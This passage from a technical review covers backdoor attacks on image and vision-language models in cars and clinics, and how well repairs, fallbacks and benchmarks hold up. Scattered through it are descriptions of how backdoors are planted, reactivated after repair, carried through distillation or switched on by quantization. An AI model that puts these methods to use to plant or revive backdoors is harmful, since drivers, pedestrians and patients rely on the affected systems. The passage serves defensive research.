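These are ordinary errors, and a backdoor planted by editing one supplier's weights would not spread to another supplier this way. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data as one cause of such errors, and poisoned data could reach several suppliers by the same route. A buyer should therefore ask about the data and base model as well as the company. A supplier's location is also a poor guide. In the MEDLEY trial, European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, less often than American ones did.

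### How other sensors can overrule a camera

Cameras, LiDAR and radar fail in different ways. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes what each contributes. A camera provides colour and fine detail but performs poorly in low light. LiDAR measures shape and distance precisely. Radar measures distance and speed, and works in fog and rain, but at low resolution.

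LiDAR or radar could detect a pedestrian that the camera misses, but neither can normally read the writing on a sign. For a misread stop sign, the best independent evidence is usually a map, which may be out of date or omit temporary signs. Tracking helps when an object disappears from the camera's detections. If the car has tracked a delivery rider for two seconds and the rider then vanishes in the middle of an open road, the tracker can keep the rider's last position and speed for a while. It cannot do this if the trigger hid the rider from the start.

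In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches their results. Suppose a trigger makes the camera miss a pedestrian 90% of the time, while LiDAR independently misses 5%. The car brakes for 9.5% of these pedestrians if both sensors must detect them, and for 95.5% if either detection is enough. Accepting either detection also causes more false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a false obstacle in 1% of scenes, the car brakes needlessly in about 2% of scenes, compared with 0.01% when both detections are required.

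In early fusion, one network receives data from both sensors, so there may be no separate LiDAR result to overrule the camera. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested camera backdoors in three networks that attach image features to LiDAR points before detecting cars. LiDAR points are sparse, so most pixels of an ordinary trigger never reach the combined network. *BadFusion* therefore used a plain-coloured square, placed where the LiDAR points were densest. It counted the attack as successful if the network drew a smaller box around the car.

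| Fusion network | ASR of three ordinary camera backdoors (%) | ASR of BadFusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39, 47, 49 | 95.3 |
| Focals Conv-F | 5, 7, 8 | 90.5 |
| EPNet | 6, 92, 95 | 92.4 |

In tests by Chaturvedi and colleagues, sensor fusion gave Focals Conv-F real protection against ordinary backdoors, but gave EPNet little protection against two of the three. A trigger designed for fusion worked against all three networks through the camera alone. In a further test on MVX-Net, the attack made the network miss cars 90% to 95% of the time. The researchers used stored street images, poisoned 15% of the training data and positioned the square trigger separately in each image, so a real sticker might work less well.

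The LiDAR detector may also have a backdoor, and *Mirage* (2026) presents a clean-label attack on such a detector. An attacker can also deceive multiple sensors at once without tampering with them. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a false object at the same place in the camera image and the LiDAR data, and deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts.

A clean second sensor does not always keep a car driving safely when its cameras are disturbed. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two simulated driving systems, not LiDAR or the other sensors. Blurring every frame cut the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, from 100 to 0.1 for one system and from 74 to 1.5 for the other. The tests used a single route, and disturbing the whole image is much cruder than a backdoor,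 but the results show how heavily a fused system can depend on its cameras. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) explains that once a network has merged features from different sensors, corrupted features from one can suppress valid ones from another.

### Fallback in a vehicle

Slowing down is the mildest response to a disagreement. It gives the sensors more time, and halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. It is risky when the traffic behind is much faster. If the car never detects a pedestrian in its path, slowing down reduces the harm but does not prevent the collision.

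Stopping on a motorway can be deadly, although it is safe in a car park. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 143 metres to stop, and may not see a stationary car from that far away in fog or around a bend. The car should therefore try to reach a hard shoulder or a side road, but it has to find one using the same cameras that are now considered unreliable. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car, but leave its design to future work.

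An attacker can also exploit the fallback. If cars stop for every suspicious sticker, an attacker can block a junction with stickers alone, without any backdoor. Caution also causes problems when nobody attacks. Sahu and colleagues tested two systems, one of which had a safety controller. That system generally lost less of its score under attack, but in normal driving it stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

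An operator can restrict where the function works, for example to roads where a map confirms every stop sign. This helps against a backdoor in sign reading, but if the trigger is a backpack, pedestrians may carry it on any street. Restrictions can also confuse drivers, who may not notice that a car that used to brake at junctions no longer does.

Restoring an earlier version of the model removes the backdoor only if that version predates the attack. It also brings back every fault that later updates corrected, and the old model may perform badly with a newer camera. Before restoring the old model across a fleet, the operator should test it on the current hardware and compare its known faults with the risk from the suspected backdoor.

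### Fallback in a clinic

A clinic can switch the model off and have radiologists read every scan unaided. This removes the backdoor's influence at once but takes more of the radiologists' time. If reading without the model takes one extra minute per scan, a clinic that reads 200 scans a day needs another 3 hours and 20 minutes of radiologist time each day. A clinic without that time will read scans later or faster, and both can harm patients. Radiologists who have long relied on the model may also be out of practice at finding what it usually marks.

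A second radiologist catches some errors that the first one misses. The two readings should be independent, for the same reason that two models should be. If the second radiologist can see the model's answer and the first radiologist's report, both may repeat the same mistake.

Automatic triage needs separate treatment because the model can cause harm before anyone looks at the scan. Suppose 60 scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. A working triage model puts a scan with a brain haemorrhage at the front. If a backdoor makes the model mark that scan as normal, it may go to the back and wait nearly five hours. If the clinic suspends triage and reads the scans in order of arrival, an urgent scan waits about two and a half hours on average. Suspending triage therefore helps the few patients whose scans contain a trigger but delays other urgent patients. As a compromise, the clinic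 could keep the triage model but set a maximum wait for every scan.

### Would a radiologist catch the error?

The usual safeguard is that a doctor makes the final decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, weakens this safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, which were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The table shows the percentage of images the radiologists rated correctly.

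| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Experience may not help in every setting. In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected the radiologists, and wrong AI predictions made their performance worse overall. A hospital therefore can't assume that assigning a senior radiologist to a suspect model solves the problem.

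A backdoor that hides disease produces a false negative, and one small experiment tested how false negatives from AI affect radiologists. In *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do about It?* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists decide which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists read the X-rays first without AI and later with supposed AI results, which were false negatives for four of the cases. They missed 2.7% of these four cases without AI and 33% with the false results.

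If a backdoor hid 100 cases like these, the radiologists would miss about 33 instead of 3. Human review would still limit the harm, but far less than their unaided accuracy suggests. The estimate rests on only four X-rays, and people in an experiment know someone is checking their answers. In a busy clinic, where most scans really are normal, radiologists may be more likely to accept a confident "normal" from the model.

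The way a clinic presents the result makes some difference. The miss rate fell to 21% when the supposed AI also outlined suspicious areas in the images it flagged, and to 27% when the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI result on file. A clinic could also have radiologists record their own finding before they see the model's answer. This should reduce the bias, but it uses some of the time the model was meant to save, and radiologists may still change their minds after seeing the answer.

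None of this protects patients if the model clears scans as normal and no radiologist reads them. The clinic could send a random 5% of the cleared scans to a radiologist who does not know the model's answer. If a backdoor hid ten tumours a month, each month's sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. The radiologist would then have to find the tumour, and someone would have to consider that the model might have missed it because of a backdoor rather than an ordinary error.

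## Whether a repaired model stays repaired

The checks described so far matter partly because a repair may not remove the backdoor. Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate (ASR) of the original trigger, and many methods bring it close to zero. But a model with a low ASR may still have most of the backdoor and just no longer respond to the specific trigger tested. This matters if an attacker can vary the trigger, or if the owner later retrains, adapts or compresses the model.

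### How quickly a backdoor returns

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and then further trained each one for five passes over 1,000 images. Between one and ten of those images, depending on the attack, had the original trigger and the attacker's label. For comparison, they gave the same extra training to a clean model and to models repaired by unlearning the real trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over four attacks. The BTI-DBF method recovers a trigger and then unlearns it.

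| Model | ASR before further training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Clean model | 0.7 | 2.7 |

A handful of images was too few to teach the clean model a backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something of the old one. The test depends on the number of images, though. Min and colleagues used five for the patch trigger because ten would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR too. FST had the lowest ASR after repair but one of the highest after further training, so the usual ranking of repairs is a poor guide to how long they last. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the backdoor had returned.

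To explain this, Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored and repaired weights in different proportions. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once backdoored weights made up more than half of the mix. After unlearning with the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs apparently stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close to the backdoored ones.

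Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing. It trains on clean images and on images with a recovered trigger, all correctly labelled, and minimises

L( W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖ )

Here W is the current set of weights, W₀ the backdoored set and ρ the length of a step from W back towards W₀. PAM calculates the correction at the end of that step, where the model responds more strongly to the trigger, and applies it to W. After further training, the ASR was 4.6%, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender could not do, but they report that the exact value matters little above 0.3.

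PAM did worse in a later test. After Zhu and colleagues retrained repaired models in their BI-BAU study, the average ASR was 45% for PAM and 12% for BI-BAU. PAM can only move away from the trigger it has recovered, and its ASR was highest (82.5%) when the trigger was a faint reflection over the image. Even after unlearning with the real trigger, that backdoor's ASR returned to 71%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, BI-BAU's ASR averaged 19% but returned to 55% for a simple patch backdoor.

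The two studies also found different results for ANP. With a patch trigger, Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% after further training, while Zhu and colleagues measured 3.6%. Both used the same type of network and the same dataset, CIFAR-10, so an owner can't infer from published figures how durable a particular repair will be.

Yang and colleagues retrained repaired copies of LLaVA, a model that writes sentences about images, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Backdoors that pruning had suppressed regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with only 50 of these examples, while the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

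### Dormant backdoors

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside repaired models. They first identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. Then they showed triggered images to the backdoored, repaired and clean models, and compared these neurons' signals layer by layer. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

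[ S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored) ] / [ 1 − S(clean, backdoored) ]

where S measures how similar two models' signals are and equals 1 if they match. A clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. If S is 0.8 for the repaired model in some layer and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer scores 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

Many repaired models had an ASR near zero but a high coefficient, and FST's was especially high. Zhu, Liang and Wu concluded that the backdoors were dormant. SAU's results in the BI-BAU study showed that a low coefficient does not prove removal either. An owner also cannot calculate the coefficient without the trigger and a clean model.

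Zhu, Liang and Wu then showed that a slightly altered trigger could activate many of these backdoors without changing the repaired model. Across seven attacks and six repair methods on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose by an average of 77 points if the attacker knew the weights and 43 points if the attacker could only submit images and read the scores. But altered triggers can also work as adversarial examples, so the comparison with clean models is essential. The table gives the altered triggers' success rates in per cent.

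| Network and images | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Repaired models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, German signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |

In the first row, the altered triggers fooled clean models almost as often as repaired ones, so most of that effect probably has nothing to do with a backdoor. On German signs, the repaired models were 11 to 14 points more vulnerable than clean ones. The Tiny ImageNet results are much better evidence of dormancy.

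Min and colleagues also raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average by altering triggered images, with little effect on clean models. But they had designed the alterations to leave a thoroughly repaired model unaffected, so the comparison between repaired and clean models is less independent than it looks.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tried adding random noise to every input as a defence. At the highest noise level, a model repaired with FST was only 67% accurate on clean images, and the altered trigger still worked 58% of the time. They suggest that future repairs should aim to lower the coefficient as well as the ASR, but acknowledge that a defender cannot optimise the coefficient directly.

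### Triggers unlike the original

An altered trigger still contains the original pattern. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) instead searched for patterns that have the same effect without containing the original. They tested CIFAR-10 models repaired with either BAN or NAD. BAN, from 2024, fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, on the assumption that disturbed backdoor neurons push predictions towards the target class. For NAD, they used a truly clean model as the teacher, which a defender would not normally have. The table gives the ASR in per cent, and random guessing would score about 10.

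| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Warp | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-dependent | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues also let the defender unlearn the real trigger. The trigger's attack success rate (ASR) then fell close to chance for every backdoor except the input-dependent one, but alternative patterns often still worked. Unlearning the alternative patterns instead mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, they still had an ASR of at least 95% afterwards for the patch, blended and warp backdoors. Each pattern was specific to one image, so the model had no common pattern to unlearn.

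They explain this with the average shift that a trigger causes in the network's internal description of an image, which is the same quantity that FIRE subtracts at runtime. In one model with a patch backdoor, they moved the descriptions of 100 clean images in the direction of this shift, without adding a trigger. The model's average confidence in the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the average shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

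Suppose a sign reader represents each sign as two numbers. The "stop" score is the first number, and the "speed limit" score is twice the second. A stop sign is represented as (4, 0), so "stop" wins by 4 to 0. The sticker adds (0, 4), so "speed limit" wins by 8 to 4. Now suppose that repair changes the earlier layers so that the sticker adds only (0, 1). "Stop" then wins by 4 to 2, and the measured ASR is zero. But the last layer still doubles the second number, so any other pattern that adds (0, 3) makes "speed limit" win by 6 to 4, and the car misreads the sign.

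This account is plausible, and it fits the finding that unlearning one pattern leaves others working. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on clean models. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class, with no guidance from the backdoor direction, also succeeded at least 97% of the time on three of the four unrepaired CIFAR-10 models. Some of the alternative triggers may therefore be adversarial examples that would have worked anyway. Min and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence that repairs leave some of the backdoor behind, because it includes a clean comparison.

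The alternative patterns also differ from image to image, so the experiment does not show that one sticker would work on every stop sign. Many-to-one triggers help the defender because a test can expose the backdoor by finding any of the patterns that activate it.

### Backdoors that pass to a new model

An owner can use a suspect model to train another instead of repairing it. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the original, called the teacher, on clean images. Carmakers have a reason to do this anyway, because a smaller model runs faster on a car's computer. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student should not learn the backdoor.

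Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, confirmed that distillation on clean images does not pass on ordinary backdoors. On ImageNet, teachers with four standard backdoors had attack success rates of 98% to 100%, while their students' rates were below 1%. The researchers then designed a backdoor that survives distillation. The attacker, who controls the teacher's training, finds a feature that many clean images already share, such as a similar-looking corner, and changes only the labels of those images to tie the feature to the target class. The clean images used for distillation also contain the feature, so the teacher's answers pass the association to the student.

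A version based on one corner of the image had an ASR of 96.2% in the student, and a version based on broad brightness patterns had 96.7%. The attack involved relabelling 3% to 5% of the training images, which lowered the teacher's clean accuracy by two to four points.

Distilling on different photographs, or even on computer-generated images, did not remove the backdoor. In a test with 50 classes, leaving the target class out of the distillation images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. But if the target class is "normal", a hospital would have to leave out every normal scan, and it cannot train a useful student model that way.

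Lee and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning against digital triggers, with mixed results. After they fine-tuned the larger teacher on 1% of the clean data, the attack success rate was still 99.8% for the brightness trigger but fell to 35% for the corner trigger. On a smaller network, fine-tuning reduced both rates to 22% or less, but clean accuracy also fell by more than ten percentage points.

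### When the product changes

Later updates are the clearest danger to a repaired model. Suppose a hospital repairs a pneumonia detector whose backdoor came from poisoned scans, but 0.5% of the scans in its archive still have the trigger and the false label. An update with 1,000 archived scans would include about five of them, without any further action by the attacker. In Min and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, five such images completely restored a patch backdoor after each of the five ordinary repairs. Planting a new backdoor typically takes 100 to 500 images, according to Abtahi's review, so a check designed to find that many could miss five. Before retraining, the hospital should find and remove the old poisoned scans, or at least have someone relabel the scans it uses.

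Adapting a model to a new scanner usually means training it on correctly labelled local images. These experiments do not show that clean training alone can revive a repaired backdoor, and a full return seems unlikely because training on clean images doesn't reinforce the attacker's answer. If the repair was a new prompt for a vision-language model, replacing that prompt to suit the scanner removes the repair. The new prompt can also introduce a new backdoor. Lee and colleagues used a learned prompt to plant backdoors in CLIP, with attack success rates of 87% and 99.8%. If the owner can choose the order, it makes sense to adapt the model first and repair it afterwards.

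Compressing a model for in-vehicle hardware often involves quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits and weights between −1.27 and 1.27, the possible values are 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.1449 becomes 0.14. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) compressed a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs this way. Its clean accuracy stayed at 96.0% and its ASR at 99.4%, but Neural Cleanse, which had detected the backdoor at full precision, no longer detected it.

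The test seems to have stopped working after compression. On CIFAR-10, the search returned the same trigger size for all ten classes, and an outlier test cannot work when every value is identical. Pandey and Ye tried four other defences, but those had missed the backdoor even at full precision, so their failure is little evidence of what compression does. The practical lesson still holds, because a missing alarm can result from either a broken test or a clean model.

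Rounding can also switch a backdoor on. Each weight changes only slightly, but an attacker who controls training can arrange for the changes to add up. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 model that was not vulnerable at full precision but had a backdoor ASR above 90% at 8 bits. An owner who tested only the full-precision model would have found nothing wrong. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes a related attack designed to work across several rounding schemes, so changing the compression tool may not help.

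### Tests to repeat after each change

Pandey and Ye recommend testing a model before compression and again in the exact form that will go into use. Together with the other experiments, this suggests six checks after an update, adaptation or compression:

1. Measure clean accuracy in every class and compare it with the previous version. Song and colleagues found that the classes a repair damages vary from one repair to another and are not always the target class, so checking the same few classes each time is not enough.
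2. Try every known or recovered trigger again. For a car, this includes printed triggers photographed with the car's own camera.
3. Search for new triggers in every class. On a compressed model, a search that needs only the outputs, such as DeBackdoor, avoids the problem with gradients. The owner should first check that it can find a deliberately planted backdoor in a model compressed the same way.
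4. Run the full-precision and compressed versions on the same clean and triggered images, and investigate any group of images on which they disagree.
5. Retrain a disposable copy briefly with a few images that contain a recovered trigger, and do the same with a clean model. An owner without a clean model could teach another copy an unrelated pattern instead. If the recovered trigger starts working much sooner, the repair was probably superficial.
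6. Recalibrate runtime defences on clean images from the current camera or scanner, because their old thresholds may no longer fit.

An owner who never recovered a trigger cannot do the fifth check and has to rely on the search in the third. A clinic that uses a vendor's online product may not know when the model has changed. It could submit the same scans every week and compare the scores. A difference would suggest that the vendor has changed something, and the clinic could then ask what changed and repeat the checks that need only the model's outputs.

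## How defences score under common tests and what they cost on clean inputs

Most of the scores so far come from each defence's designers, who chose the models and attacks to test. Two groups can therefore report very different results for the same method, as happened with ZIP, I-BAU and ANP. An owner choosing a method needs scores from a shared test and needs to know what the method does to clean inputs.

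### From handwritten digits to photographs

In 2025, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly 60% of which deal with models that have already been trained. Most papers used small images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The newest of the five most-used attacks dates from 2021. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy, and about 5% reported running time. By the reviewers' own count, about 58% of papers tested against an adaptive attacker, although they also write that researchers almost never do this.

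They then ran 16 defences (15 in some places in the paper) against five attacks on four types of network, completing 2,798 experiments. The defences did worse on harder images. On MNIST, the repair method NAD kept the attack success rate (ASR) at roughly 10% to 18% with clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, NAD still removed patch and blended triggers, but the clean-label attack NARCISSUS generally survived unless a defence ruined the model. On ImageNet, NAD failed completely.

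The table gives averages in per cent for models trained on data that was 5% poisoned. BadExpert and Scale-Up check for triggered inputs at runtime. Models with no attack and no defence averaged 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. The averages leave out runs that failed, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | When it acts | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
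|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | Repair | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| NAD | Repair | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| BadExpert | Runtime | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Scale-Up | Runtime | 78.0 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 19.0 |
| Metasift | Before training | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |

NAD's 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is what a model gets by giving every image the same label. The ASR is then 100% if that label is the target class and zero otherwise, so an average of 50% probably means that about half of the ruined models gave every image the target label. I-BAU's low ASR on ImageNet is also poor evidence of repair, because the model could hardly recognise anything.

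Only Metasift remained effective on ImageNet. It picks out clean examples from a poisoned training set before training, so an owner who has a finished model without the training data cannot use it. It also left models almost useless on CIFAR-100.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. An owner who saw clean accuracy fall to 1% would try again with gentler settings. The experiments therefore show that the defaults don't carry over to large photographs, but they don't show that repair is impossible there. Class-wise prompts and OrthoPurify removed backdoors from CLIP models that classify ImageNet photographs, though their designers chose the settings.

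Scores also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half of them. An owner who repairs a model once will see its clean accuracy but not its ASR.

### A rating that rewards a ruined model

*BackdoorBench* (2024) is a shared software framework for such comparisons. It covers 12 attacks, 16 defences, four networks and four datasets at five poisoning rates, or 11,492 pairs of attack and defence in all. Researchers often sum up each pair with the defence effectiveness rating:

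DER = ½ · [ max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1 ]

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Suppose a repair cuts the ASR from 100% to zero but also cuts clean accuracy from 70% to 1%. Its rating is ½ · (1 − 0.69 + 1), or about 0.66, so the ruined model scores higher than the untouched one. Anyone who checked the clean accuracy would see that the model is unusable, but damage to a single class is much easier to miss.

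### Damage to a single class

Song and colleagues compare each class before and after repair:

loss in class c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

The worst-class loss is the largest of these values. The change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes for each class, weighted by the class's share of the test images. If accuracy on one of 43 equally common signs falls by 30 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 30/43, or 0.7 points. If that sign makes up 0.5% of the test images, overall accuracy falls by 0.15 points. If accuracy on another equally common sign rises by 30 points, overall accuracy does not change.

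They tested six repair methods on three kinds of trigger. For each repair, they kept the version of the model with the best overall clean accuracy among those with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or less, as a researcher following the usual criteria might. The table shows the results for the white-square trigger. ASR is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Repair | ASR, German signs | Overall change, signs | Worst-class loss, signs | Overall change, CIFAR-100 | Worst-class loss, CIFAR-100 |
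|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.92 | +0.47 | 7.5 | −0.58 | 13.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.00 | +0.94 | 10.7 | −0.55 | 16.0 |
| NAD | 2.07 | +0.28 | 10.2 | −8.98 | 30.3 |
| ANP | 3.37 | −0.33 | 7.1 | −1.91 | 52.0 |
| I-BAU | 0.01 | −1.01 | 29.4 | −4.60 | 29.0 |
| D3 | 0.01 | +0.44 | 17.2 | −7.72 | 29.7 |

On the traffic signs, I-BAU almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered overall accuracy by only one point, but accuracy on one kind of sign fell by 29 points. Its effectiveness rating would still be high, at 0.97.

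Some of the smaller losses may be chance, because the worst-class loss is the largest of many noisy numbers. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a harmless repair switched ten answers in each class between right and wrong, with each switch equally likely to help or hurt, the worst of the 100 classes would still typically lose six to eight points. Chance can't plausibly explain a loss of 29 or 52 points.

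In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition, even though the repair has to weaken the model's tendency to choose that class. With the warp trigger on traffic signs, the target class lost nothing under any of the six methods, while some other class lost between 5 and 16 points. The target class was the worst hit with ANP on CIFAR-100, where it lost 52 points.

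Song and colleagues measured how much the damaged classes vary between repairs. They listed the worst-hit fifth of classes for each method, then compared lists by dividing the number of classes on both by the number on either. The median overlap was 0.22, about the score for two lists of eight signs with three in common. The damage also depends on the type of network. After ANP removed a warp backdoor on CIFAR-100, the worst-hit fifth of classes lost an average of 2.6 points in one network and 15.4 in another.

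A carmaker that retests a repaired model on every sign should use images that were not part of the repair, because the model may have memorised the repair images. The carmaker therefore needs a second set of trusted images, which most studies of repair do not count among the defender's requirements.

### What repair costs a model with no backdoor

A drop in clean accuracy after repair combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect that the same procedure would have on any model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) separated the two by training a twin for each backdoored model, with the same network, training recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned images. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so they used ten poisoned images out of 50,000 and checked that these did not implant a backdoor. They then applied the same defence to both models.

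The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. A negative number is a gain.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The right-hand column shows how much accuracy a clean model loses when its owner repairs it after a false alarm. For SAU and I-BAU, this loss is larger than the loss on the backdoored model, which is the only one papers normally report. This is partly because poisoning had already lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by about two points, leaving them less accuracy to lose and some that repair could restore.

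Two of the figures understate the losses a defender could face. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its test finds a backdoor. It wrongly flagged five of the 11 twins, and those five lost an average of 2.7 points. BackdoorBench uses the ASR, which a defender doesn't know, to choose how much ANP prunes. When Xu and colleagues chose by clean accuracy instead, as a defender would have to, the twin's loss rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

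If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost of repairing it is

(1 − p) · loss on the twin + p · loss on the backdoored model

In the earlier example of a test that flagged 585 models, about 15% of the flagged models had a backdoor. At that share (p = 0.15), NAD would lower accuracy on clean inputs by an average of 0.85 × 0.33 + 0.15 × 2.10, or 0.6 points, and Fine-Pruning would lower it by about 0.9. The usual comparison includes only backdoored models, where Fine-Pruning lowers accuracy less than NAD does. Xu and colleagues found several such reversals with the patch trigger, but none that were statistically significant with a warp or blended trigger. These results are a reason to measure the accuracy loss on both clean and backdoored models, but they don't establish a general ranking of the defences.

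The size of the clean set matters as much as the choice of method. On models with no backdoor, Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, 2.2 points with 5% and 0.3 points with all of it. Two papers could therefore report very different losses for the same method.

Plain fine-tuning is only an apparent exception to this pattern. With 1% of the data, it lowered clean accuracy by just 0.3 points because it changed the models very little, and it removed the backdoor from none of the ten poisoned models. It removed the backdoor from all ten when the defender had the full training set.

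### Repairs that seem to improve the model

Some papers report that clean accuracy went up after repair. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to one setting in BackdoorBench. Training normally starts with large adjustments to the weights and makes them smaller towards the end, so that the model can settle. For three of the 16 attacks, including the warp and the input-dependent trigger, the configuration scheduled the first reduction for pass 100 through the data, but training stopped at that pass, so the reduction never happened and the models were undertrained. Fine-tuning with shrinking adjustments then completed the training and raised accuracy.

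To check this, they swapped the setting between two attacks and changed nothing else. The table gives each twin's results over 11 training runs. The last column averages the results for fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

| Training recipe | Adjustments shrink? | Accuracy before repair (%) | Loss from repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, original setting | No | 91.5 | −1.84 |
| Warp, changed setting | Yes | 94.2 | 0.78 |
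| Patch, original setting | Yes | 93.7 | 0.50 |
| Patch, changed setting | No | 91.1 | −2.08 |

The gain depends on the schedule, not the type of attack. It does not show up in the effectiveness rating, where max(0, …) records any gain as a drop of zero.

Of 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on these undertrained models to claim that repair did not reduce accuracy. One of them reported that its method, TSBD, gave a higher average accuracy than no defence. On a properly trained counterpart, TSBD lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Undertraining may also explain some of the gains that Song and colleagues measured. Fine-Pruning raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by five points in models with an input-dependent trigger, which had the lowest starting accuracy of the three attacks.

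Repair does improve an undertrained model, but ordinary further training would probably help as much. A carmaker with a well-trained sign reader should expect repair to reduce its accuracy on clean inputs.

Xu and colleagues ran all their vision experiments on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the size of these losses on clean inputs may not carry over to scans or road scenes. Someone who bought a finished product also wouldn't have the twin, so Xu and colleagues suggest substituting an independently trained clean model with the same network and training recipe. This gave a fairly accurate estimate for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, but for I-BAU and ANP the results varied too much between training runs for a single model to be enough.

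### Where the clean set comes from

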